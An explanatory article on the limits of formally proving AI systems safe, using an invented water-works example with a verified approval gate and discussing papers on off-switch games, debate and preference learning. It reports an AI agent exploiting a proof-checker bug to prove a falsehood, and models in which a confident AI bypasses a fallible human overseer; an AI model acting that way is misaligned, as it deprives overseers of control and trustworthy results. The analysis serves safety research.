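# Assumptions about human behavior and adversaries that no testing can verify

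## What a safety proof takes for granted about people, attackers and the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and aircraft controllers. In the 2020s, several researchers proposed it for AI systems too, arguing that testing alone cannot justify the confidence that dangerous uses require. Every such proof starts from premises that it takes as given. When an AI system works among people, some premises concern what those people will do, and others concern what an attacker can do. Usually another premise, often unwritten, is that the proof's makers left out nothing relevant about the world. Tests can confirm some premises. A residual assumption is a premise that the safety conclusion depends on and that remains unconfirmed after all feasible testing.

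### The parts of a safety proof

A machine-checked safety proof has three parts. The specification states exactly what must never happen, such as the chlorine in a town's water leaving a given range. The world model is a formal description of the system's surroundings, including people. The derivation is a chain of logical steps showing that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. A computer program called the verifier checks every step. The proof therefore rules out the forbidden outcome only if the real surroundings behave as the model describes.

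Proof has a logical attraction over testing. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that safety is a claim about every input and every length of run (logicians call a claim of this form $\Pi_1$). A passed test settles one input for one length of run. A finite list of passed tests doesn't settle the rest unless someone knows the list is complete, and nobody knows that for a real computer with billions of bits of memory.

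A finite proof can cover all the cases without checking each one, usually by relying on an invariant. This is a property of the system's state that meets three conditions: it holds in every starting state, every step of the program preserves it, and every state that has it is safe. Each condition concerns one state or one step, so an engineer can establish it from the code. Together they give safety for runs of any length, by induction on the number of steps.

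Kang and Kim then ask where the risk goes once such a proof exists, and they name four conditions that the proof depends on and cannot supply:

- The verifier must be sound, that is, accept only genuine derivations.
- The logical theory behind it must be consistent.
- The formal definitions must capture what people mean by safety.
- The model that engineers proved safe must match the system that they deployed.

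The verifier condition can fail in practice. In 2026 the maintainers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several soundness bugs, one of which an AI agent had already used to produce two separate proofs of a falsehood. Still, mathematicians accept the first three conditions as shared background. Kang and Kim argue that the match between model and deployed system is different "because an adversary tests it on the deployed system". Premises about operators, attackers and unforeseen situations mostly fall under this condition.

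### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of this programme for AI, gathering several earlier research agendas under one definition. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation continues. The definition also places a demanding requirement on the world model, which must cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

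They want a world model because, without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether those outputs lead to harm. They also doubt that test records can replace a world model. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only as long as everyone on the road keeps behaving as before. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate no longer holds.

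Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. Instead of predicting what each person will do, their world model lists a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for all of them. The proof then has to assume only that the operator's behaviour is in the set. This is a real improvement, but it is still an assumption, and the set cannot grow without limit. If safety depends on an operator refusing bad requests, the verifier cannot prove the system safe when the set includes approving them.

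Proponents of using world models argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, whose Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024. The programme originally planned to show frontier AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". The plan has since changed considerably. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities without special funding. ARIA moved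 £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for modelling and proof, and replaced a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure with work on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the programme at £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects on proving production software and hardware secure.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. According to the thesis, as AI takes over the work of finding proofs, what people have to trust is increasingly the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Making proofs easier to find does not make an assumption about an operator more likely to be true.

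### A theorem from 2026 and its premises

A recent theorem shows how much a safety proof can depend on its premises. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system, the Predictor, that assigns probabilities to statements and has no goals of its own. Its training pushes it towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed body of data. It is "disinterested" in the sense that its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too far.

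What could go wrong is that training happens to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern needed to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that at every training step $t$

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

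The proof groups all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures their distance from the ideal answers. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so it has the same upper bound.

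Nobody is likely to dispute that algebra. The question is whether the two quantities are small, and the theorem itself requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which a factor of a billion would satisfy. These are the main premises of the wider safety argument, with the support that Bengio and colleagues offer for each:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Training does not greatly enrich the dangerous share ($C_{\text{bad}}$ is small) | Informal: no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors |
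| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band at the start ($R_{\text{shell}}$ is small) | Informal: harm needs many coordinated errors; no proof yet for any specific scenario |
| Training ignores the consequences of predictions | A design requirement, hard to certify from outside behaviour |
| Even the ideal reasoner, behind the guardrail, stays within the harm limit | None in general; each deployment must check it or assume it |
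| Nobody has chosen the data so as to steer the result | Informal: such an attack seems difficult, and unlikely to arise by accident |

The paper uses a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors could be. Suppose that harming the chatbot's users takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users, and that one Predictor in 100 makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the dangerous share would be $10^{-20000}$. The paper states that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. A single blind spot that skewed all ten thousand judgements the same way would make the figure meaningless. An experiment could refute the premise that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them in a band, but finding none would not prove it.

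The paper is unusually open about this. It reserves the labels "Theorem" and "Proposition" for what follows deductively, and uses "Claim", "Argument" and "Assumption" for the rest. The case for the two quantities being small is in the remarks around the theorem, so a reader who looked only at the labels would miss it. Bengio and colleagues also say that they leave out people who misuse an honest Predictor, attackers who feed it adversarial queries, and hazards the data contain too little information about. Much simpler systems have these gaps too.

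### The assurance case

Justifying the decision to switch a system on takes more than a theorem with premises, so safety engineers write an assurance case, also called a safety case. This is a structured argument from evidence to a top claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that the argument is meant to support. Evidence is material that directly supports a claim, such as a test record, an inspection report or a checked proof. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case may be wrong. For example, if a case for the Predictor cited the theorem as evidence, "training may have increased the dangerous share" would be a defeater.

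### A water works with a proved gate

In an invented example, an AI agent at a water works proposes changes to the chemical doses. A human operator reads each proposal and rejects it or approves it with a digital signature. A small program called the gate sits between the agent and the pumps and executes only changes that carry a valid approval. The agent makes 2,000 proposals a year, of which 20 are harmful. The owner's target is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of any harmful dose in a year.

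Engineers have proved the gate correct, using the invariant "every change executed so far carried a valid approval". The invariant holds at the start because the gate has executed nothing. Each step preserves it because the one instruction that executes a change runs only after the signature check succeeds. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this sort for a small agent framework. It also lists the assumptions that the proof still relies on, including that the agent can act on the world only through the gate. We assume that engineers at the water works have confirmed this by tracing the wiring.

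The safety theorem is that the gate executes no harmful dose, provided that three premises hold:

- **H** (the operator): the operator never approves a harmful proposal.
- **A** (the attacker): nobody else can produce a valid approval.
- **N** (novelty): the plant model that defines "harmful" covers every state the plant enters.

The derivation runs by contradiction.

1. Suppose that the gate executes a change that harms the town.
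2. The plant was in some state at that moment. By N the model covers that state, so the change is harmful in the sense that the proof uses.
3. By the gate's invariant, the change carried a valid approval. This step needs only the gate's code.
4. By A, nobody but the operator can have produced that approval, so the operator approved the change.
5. The operator therefore approved a harmful proposal, which contradicts H. The supposition in step 1 is false.

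The derivation doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or competence, so it holds even if the agent is confused or hostile. But this generality requires H to hold for even the most persuasive harmful proposal the agent could ever write. Each premise can also fail while the gate works exactly as proved. A tired operator might sign a harmful proposal at the end of a night shift, or a thief might copy the signing key. A flood could wash a solvent missing from the plant model into the reservoir, where it reacts with a dose that the model classes as safe.

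The theorem connects to the owner's target through a simple bound. A harmful dose requires at least one false premise, so, setting aside errors in the verifier and the wiring,

$$\Pr(\text{harmful dose in a year}) \le \Pr(\text{H false}) + \Pr(\text{A false}) + \Pr(\text{N false}).$$

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. To meet the target using this bound, the three probabilities must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

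Suppose first that A and N are certain, and that the operator wrongly approves each harmful proposal with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful dose in a year is $1-(1-q)^{20}$. To keep that chance at 1 in 1,000, $q$ must be about 1 in 20,000. If the operator caught 99 of every 100 harmful proposals, the chance of at least one harmful dose each year would be 18 per cent.

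N can be treated in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If each of the 2,000 proposals counts as a step and N gets the whole allowance, the chance that a proposal arrives while the plant is in a state outside the model must be no more than about 1 in 2 million.

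## How to decide whether a premise can be tested

The water works needs an operator who wrongly approves no more than about 1 in 20,000 harmful proposals, even if nothing else ever goes wrong. Before the owner spends any money, a short calculation can show whether trials could establish such a figure. Some premises can be tested in an afternoon with a measuring instrument, but others would remain unsettled even after a century of perfect results.

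### Five steps for each premise

1. Write the premise as a quantified statement. Spell out "every", "some", "never" or "at most 1 in 100", and say which people, situations and period it covers.
2. Name an observation that would refute it.
3. Name an observation that would confirm it. This must be something unlikely to happen if the premise were false.
4. Work out how many observations the safety argument needs and what they would cost.
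5. Ask whether the conditions of the test match the conditions of service.

The wording in step 1 determines much of what testing can show. A single counterexample refutes a statement about every case, but favourable cases can't establish it unless they include every case. One instance establishes a statement that something exists, but no failed search refutes it. Some statements combine "every" and "some" in a way that examples can neither establish nor refute, such as "every flaw in the signature software will eventually come to light". A flaw that nobody has found yet doesn't refute this, because somebody may find it later, and each discovery confirms it only for one flaw. No finite record strictly proves or refutes a statement about a rate, such as "the operator misses at most 1 harmful proposal in 100", but a record can fit the statement so badly that nobody would go on believing it.

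Step 2 is useful even if nobody carries out the test. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that having to name the refuting evidence exposes vague claims and hidden assumptions. One example is the claim that "a properly trained operator never approves a harmful proposal". If an operator approves one, a defender of the claim can reply that the training can't have been proper. The claim becomes refutable only when its author defines proper training in advance.

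The answers place each premise in one of four classes:

- Testable: feasible tests could refute the premise, or support it as strongly as the safety argument needs. "This pump cannot deliver more than 5 litres an hour" is testable with a flow meter.
- Testable only in a weaker form: feasible tests could support a higher failure rate or a narrower range of conditions, but not the statement that the argument uses.
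- Refutable but not confirmable: an observation could show that the premise is false, but no feasible set of observations would count strongly in its favour.
- Neither: no feasible observation would count strongly either way.

Anyone can weaken a premise until some test confirms it. A weaker form, such as an upper bound on a yearly probability, is therefore useful only if it is strong enough to support the safety argument. If the safety conclusion requires the full-strength premise and no test can verify it, that premise is a residual assumption.

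### Why tests fall short

Some premises cover every possible strategy or situation. "No wording will persuade the operator to approve a harmful dose" covers every text that an AI agent could write, and a tester who has tried 10,000 wordings has tried almost none of them. The gate's invariant covers every case too, but engineers could prove it from the gate's code, and they have no equivalent description of the operator to work from.

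Other premises can't be tested because they concern events that are too rare. Suppose a dam is considered safe because a flood large enough to breach it is expected only once in 10,000 years on average. River records covering 150 years can't show whether the true interval is 10,000 years or 2,000, because in either case they would most likely contain no such flood.

Testing can also change the behaviour being tested. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, recorded every use of the hand-sanitiser dispensers in a German intensive-care unit, and on ten mornings a student also watched the staff openly. While the student watched, staff cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions the rules required. Rahe and colleagues used the dispenser records to estimate an unobserved rate of about 53 per cent. (The averages they report, 3.9 uses per patient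 per hour with the student and 2.6 without, suggest a rate nearer 47 per cent.) Use returned to its old level as soon as the observation ended. When a well-known hygiene specialist watched staff in the same unit, compliance was 80 to 85 per cent. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* found 40 per cent compliance in São Paulo with no human observer present, and 65 to 71 per cent with one.

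A premise about the future may turn out to be false because conditions change after the test. Twenty years of clean river samples are weak evidence that the river will be clean next year if a paint factory opens upstream in the spring.

Sometimes rival hypotheses predict the same observations. For example, if the test button on a smoke alarm checks only the buzzer, the alarm will beep whether or not its sensor works, so pressing the button repeatedly provides no evidence about the sensor.

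### The arithmetic of rare failures

Rarity is the easiest of these obstacles to measure. If the operator misses each harmful proposal with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

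This is the rule of three, which drug-safety specialists use when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of 3,000 patients had the side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thorough the detection was. The same advice applies to operators, because a trial counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a miss.

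For H, the required miss rate of 0.00005 calls for about 60,000 trials without a miss. At 20 harmful proposals a year, that would take 3,000 years. A single miss raises the number of trials needed to about 95,000.

N's limit of 1 uncovered state in 2 million proposals requires 6 million clean proposals, which would also take 3,000 years at 2,000 proposals a year. The two figures match because both limits come from the same target. Any premise that may fail in at most 1 year in 1,000 needs about 3,000 failure-free years of ordinary service to support it.

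The owner could speed up testing by planting harmful proposals. If the operator spends two minutes on each, 60,000 of them take 2,000 hours, or about one working year. But an operator who sees only harmful proposals will soon reject everything, so the test no longer resembles the job. To keep the usual share of 1 harmful proposal in 100, the owner would have to show the operator 6 million proposals, which would take about a hundred working years to review.

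Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They allow an exception for systems that are slow in service but quick to test. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for one copy falls to 16 days. The gate at the water works may well be such a system, since it handles only 2,000 proposals a year, but tests of the operator can't be sped up this way because people read at the same speed in a test as at work.

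Multiplying the error rates of separate checks can meet a requirement too strict to test directly, but it adds the premise that the errors are independent. Suppose two operators check every proposal and each misses 1 in 150, a rate that 450 clean trials per operator could support. If their misses are independent, both miss the same proposal only once in 22,500, which meets the requirement. But two people at the end of the same night shift may well fail together.

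Butler and Finelli analysed the same reasoning for programs that separate teams write to one specification. If two such programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts that they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if joint failures actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. At these levels of reliability, experiments can refute the independence premise but cannot confirm it.

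Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route, treating probability as degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, should give it the probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours without failure. After a thousand perfect hours, the chance of a second thousand is therefore only one half. Counting trials instead of hours, the operator would need about 20,000 clean trials before the chance of handling the next 20 correctly reached 99.9 per cent. That is 1,000 years instead of 3,000. The difference arises because the rule of three asks for 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below the limit, while the Bayesian formula averages over the values that $q$ may have.

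Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but they need their own support. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million from the start. A good track record provides only limited support. If ten earlier products of the same method all met the standard, an observer who started from ignorance should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The water works requires its operator to fail no more than half that often.

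According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Evidence that separates a claim from its denial

All these sample sizes assume that every trial bears on the premise. To check this, one can ask how much more probable the evidence $E$ is if the claim $C$ is true than if it is false:

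$$\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Evidence supports the claim to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1. If the ratio is 1, the evidence makes no difference, and if it is below 1, the evidence counts against the claim. The odds on $C$ after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. The ratio is one of several confirmation measures, which are ways of scoring how far evidence supports a claim. I. J. Good used its logarithm, an idea from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing.

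*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, recommends this kind of weighing, though usually with rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of numbers. Its example is a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether each result is correct. Suppose an oracle has passed extensive checks against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed. An oracle that is wrong about the new requirements would have passed those checks just as easily, so without further information about the oracle, the checks are not evidence that it is sound.

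The same can happen with the operator. Let $C$ be the claim that the operator misses no more than 1 harmful proposal in 20,000 in service. The rival claim is that the operator is equally careful when watched but misses 1 in 10 otherwise. The owner announces 500 tests, and the operator passes them all. The probability of this is about 0.975 under either claim, so the ratio is 1. If the rival claim were that the operator misses 1 in 10,000 when watched, the ratio would be 1.03.

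Known tests catch other kinds of carelessness. An operator who misses 1 in 100 whether watched or not would pass all 500 tests with probability 0.0066, which gives a ratio of nearly 150. But if $C$ is false, the operator could be of either sort. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the probability that $C$ is false belongs to operators who are as careful as $C$ requires, but only when watched. Then the ratio can never exceed $1/w$, which is 5 if $w$ is one fifth, however many known tests the operator passes.

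Hidden tests would do much better here, provided that the operator can't tell them from ordinary work. An operator who misses 1 in 10 when unwatched would pass 50 hidden tests in a row with probability 0.005, so 50 passes give a ratio of about 190. Hidden tests don't solve the problem of rarity, though, because the same 50 passes give a ratio of only 1.02 for telling a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

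This also explains why more of the same evidence soon stops helping. After 500 passes, another pass is no surprise. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) shows from the rules of probability that new evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the old evidence alone but likely if the claim is also true. Records of how long the operator spent reading ordinary proposals on unsupervised nights might add more than another 500 known tests.

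### Falsification and its critics

The second step of the procedure draws heavily on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. Herley and van Oorschot urge security researchers to follow Popper, and also review the difficulties his critics raised, several of which arise in ordinary safety work.

In the raven paradox, a white shoe seems to support "all ravens are black", because that claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". H has the same form, since "the operator rejects every harmful proposal" is equivalent to "every proposal that the operator approves is harmless". Whether the nearly 2,000 harmless proposals that the operator approves each year support H depends on how an auditor finds them. An auditor who picks out harmless proposals and notes that the operator approved them learns nothing about H,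 because an operator who signed everything unread would have approved them too. An auditor who draws 500 approvals at random and finds them all harmless does gain evidence for H, because about 1 in 100 approvals would be harmful if the operator signed everything unread.

A supporting instance can even count against a claim. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black, while the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so drawing one is evidence that not all ravens are black. If the operator at the water works catches 30 harmful proposals in a month, those are 30 instances in favour of H. But they also suggest that the agent is producing far more than 20 a year, which gives the operator many more chances to miss one.

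Another difficulty is that people can attach an unrelated claim to a testable one. "The operator never approves a harmful proposal and nobody can forge a signature" can be refuted, and it is consistent with every clean trial of the operator, but those trials don't test whether anyone can forge a signature. The procedure therefore considers one premise at a time.

Refutation is also complicated, because an observation contradicts a claim only in combination with other assumptions (the Duhem–Quine thesis). Suppose that the operator approves a planted harmful proposal. H looks false, but the operator may have recognised the drill and approved the proposal anyway, or the plant model may have wrongly classed the dose as harmful. Because excuses are easy to find afterwards, it helps if the testers write down beforehand which results they will accept as a refutation.

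### The three premises of the water works

Herley and van Oorschot value a formal guarantee because it concentrates doubt on the assumptions. The gate's proof has done this and leaves three premises. The procedure gives the following results for them.

| Premise | What would refute it | What clean tests would support | How service differs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (operator) | The operator approves a harmful proposal | After 300 trials, a miss rate below 1 in 100 | The operator may be less attentive when unwatched | Testable only in a weaker form |
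| A (attacker) | Someone else produces a valid approval | These testers failed, with their methods and budget | Attackers choose their own methods and moment | Refutable but not confirmable |
| N (novelty) | Instruments show a state outside the model | No such state appeared on these instruments | New states may arise, including ones that no instrument registers | Refutable where instruments would register the state; otherwise neither |

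The weaker form of H is usable but far from sufficient. A miss rate of 1 in 100 is 200 times the required rate, and even this figure holds only if the operator behaves the same way in service as in the trials.

If testers fail to break in, that result gives no comparable failure rate for a different attacker with more time. Herley and van Oorschot note that nobody can ever verify an assumption that attackers cannot do something. Parts of A may still be testable. For example, an engineer can check that the gate refuses an approval signed with an expired key. Moving such parts into separate premises shrinks the untestable remainder.

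N is the hardest premise to classify. If the reservoir's acidity leaves the modelled range, a meter will show it. But the solvent that a flood washes in might not change any meter reading, and then the first observation to refute N could be illness in the town, which comes too late to be useful as a test. Some methods estimate how often unseen situations arise, but they rely on assumptions about how the future resembles the record.

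### The objection that nothing is ever verified

A sceptic could say that this sorting relies on a distinction that doesn't exist. Since Hume, philosophers have accepted that no number of favourable observations establishes a general claim about the world. Even the pump's maximum flow is uncertain, because the meter may be faulty or the pump may behave differently tomorrow. If "testable" means "possible to verify", every premise about the world is a residual assumption. Hardly any premise is one if "testable" means only that some evidence is relevant, since even a failed break-in counts a little in favour of A.

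The sceptic is right about verification, but the procedure doesn't require certainty. It measures how well the available evidence separates a premise from its denial, and premises differ greatly in this respect. Suppose that a flow meter would miss an excessive flow once in 1,000 tests. One good reading then gives a ratio of about 1,000, and a second meter of a different make can raise it further. For the operator who may be attentive only when watched, 500 tests the operator knew about gave a ratio of 1. The philosopher Deborah Mayo draws the same distinction with her notion of a severe test, one that a claim would be unlikely to pass unless it were true. Popper refused to say when anyone may rely on a theory that has survived its tests, but an owner deciding whether to switch on the gate needs an answer.

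This scale has no natural boundary, so the owner has to choose one and record it. A premise with a ratio of 10 might be good enough for a garden sprinkler but inadequate for a town's drinking water. The boundary also depends on the budget, because more money makes more tests feasible.

A harder problem for this reply is that estimating $P(E\mid\text{not } C)$ requires a list of the ways the claim could be false, and any that are left out have no effect on the estimate. Engineers know the short list for a pump well, but the list for A would have to include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Any ratio the owner calculates from a failed break-in is therefore partly a guess, and A should stay among the residual assumptions even when every test has gone well.

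## Premises about operators, overseers and users

Premise H at the water works concerns a single operator. Several theorems about AI in general depend on similar premises about the people who switch an AI off, judge its arguments or rate its answers. Such a premise is usually a simple rule for how a person chooses. The rule makes the proof possible, but it covers far more choices than anyone could observe.

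### People in AI theorems

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would let a person switch it off. The robot in its model wants whatever the human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The action is worth $U$ to the human, which is negative if the action is harmful, and switching off is worth 0. If the human is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, then waiting is never worse for the robot than its other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

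If the human makes mistakes, the result depends on how sure the robot is. Imagine that the agent at the water works could bypass the operator. It believes that a dose is worth 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, so acting at once is worth 0.45 on average. If the operator decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.95(1-e) - 0.5e = 0.95 - 1.45e,$$

which beats 0.45 as long as $e$ is below about 34 per cent. If the agent were 99.9 per cent sure that the dose was good, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a robot that is certain of $U$ should wait only for a perfectly rational human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that deferring is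 never optimal for an AI without uncertainty if the human's rationality is limited.

In this model, an unreliable overseer therefore lets some harmful actions through and gives a confident AI a reason not to ask her. The gate at the water works prevents the second problem because the agent cannot bypass it.

Even perfect rationality isn't enough if the human lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

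| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best rule is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks about new code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So under the best joint plan, the AI bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

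These models also assume that the human is paying attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets the human choose whether to oversee the AI at all, and its model reduces to the off-switch game only if, among other conditions, she always chooses to oversee.

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They proved that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can check only short arguments can reach correct answers to much harder questions. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step, and the proof's premise is that the judge decides that step correctly.

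Developers also train AI systems on human ratings. A rater compares pairs of answers, and a program infers a score $r$ for each answer, usually by assuming that the rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes at random and make fewer of them as the difference in quality grows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well, and can bound the error in the inferred scores if their choices follow a rule of this kind. If the paper assumes only that they learn to do about as well as the best fixed strategy, it can recover their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. The paper also notes that a person could follow the noisy rule perfectly only by estimating the value of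 every option perfectly.

| Theorem | Premise about the person | What tests can measure | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | She allows an action exactly when it is good for her | How often she decides correctly when testers know the right answer | Whether she would do so for every action a more capable AI might propose |
| Debate | The judge decides the last step correctly | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Accuracy against stronger debaters when nobody knows the answer |
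| Learning from ratings | Raters err at random, and less when the difference is large | How consistent raters are, and how often they agree | Whether a consistent choice reflects a preference or a shared mistake |

### The same behaviour from opposite wants

More behavioural data would not close the gap in the last row. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what a person wants from how the person errs. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which includes all the person's biases and turns $R$ into behaviour. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

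Any reward function can fit a person's policy $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. This is true even if an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help identify the reward function.

Suppose an operator at the water works has two options, to approve or to reject, and always approves long proposals that arrive at night. Three explanations fit equally well:

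| Explanation | Value of approving | Value of rejecting | How the operator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to approve | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| Wants to reject | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Approves out of habit |

An assistant instructed to give the operator what she wants should approve such proposals for her if the first explanation is true and block them if the second is. The two explanations make the same predictions, so evidence can't change their relative probability, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out for a similar pair. The ratio used earlier to weigh evidence is 1 for every observation.

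The second explanation looks absurd, but preferring simple explanations does not exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p,R)$. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back turns any pair into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's true wants and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The explanation "doesn't care" is among the simplest, because it requires little more than the behaviour itself.

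A realistic account would probably be much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine.

Random errors don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the operator approves 80 per cent of the long proposals, so that the log-odds of approval are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) breaks such log-odds down as

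$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta v,$$

where $v$ is how strongly the person prefers the option, $\beta$ is how much attention she pays, and $\eta$ is her default tendency to choose it anyway. With no default and $\beta=1$, the operator prefers approving by 1.39. With a default of 2.39, perhaps because the approve button is already highlighted, she prefers *rejecting* by 1. The paper proves that any set of preferences can fit the data in this way. A larger model or more ratings of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right.

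### How much behaviour can still reveal

People work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and how people usually go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. Any normative assumption that a safety argument needs is therefore a residual assumption.

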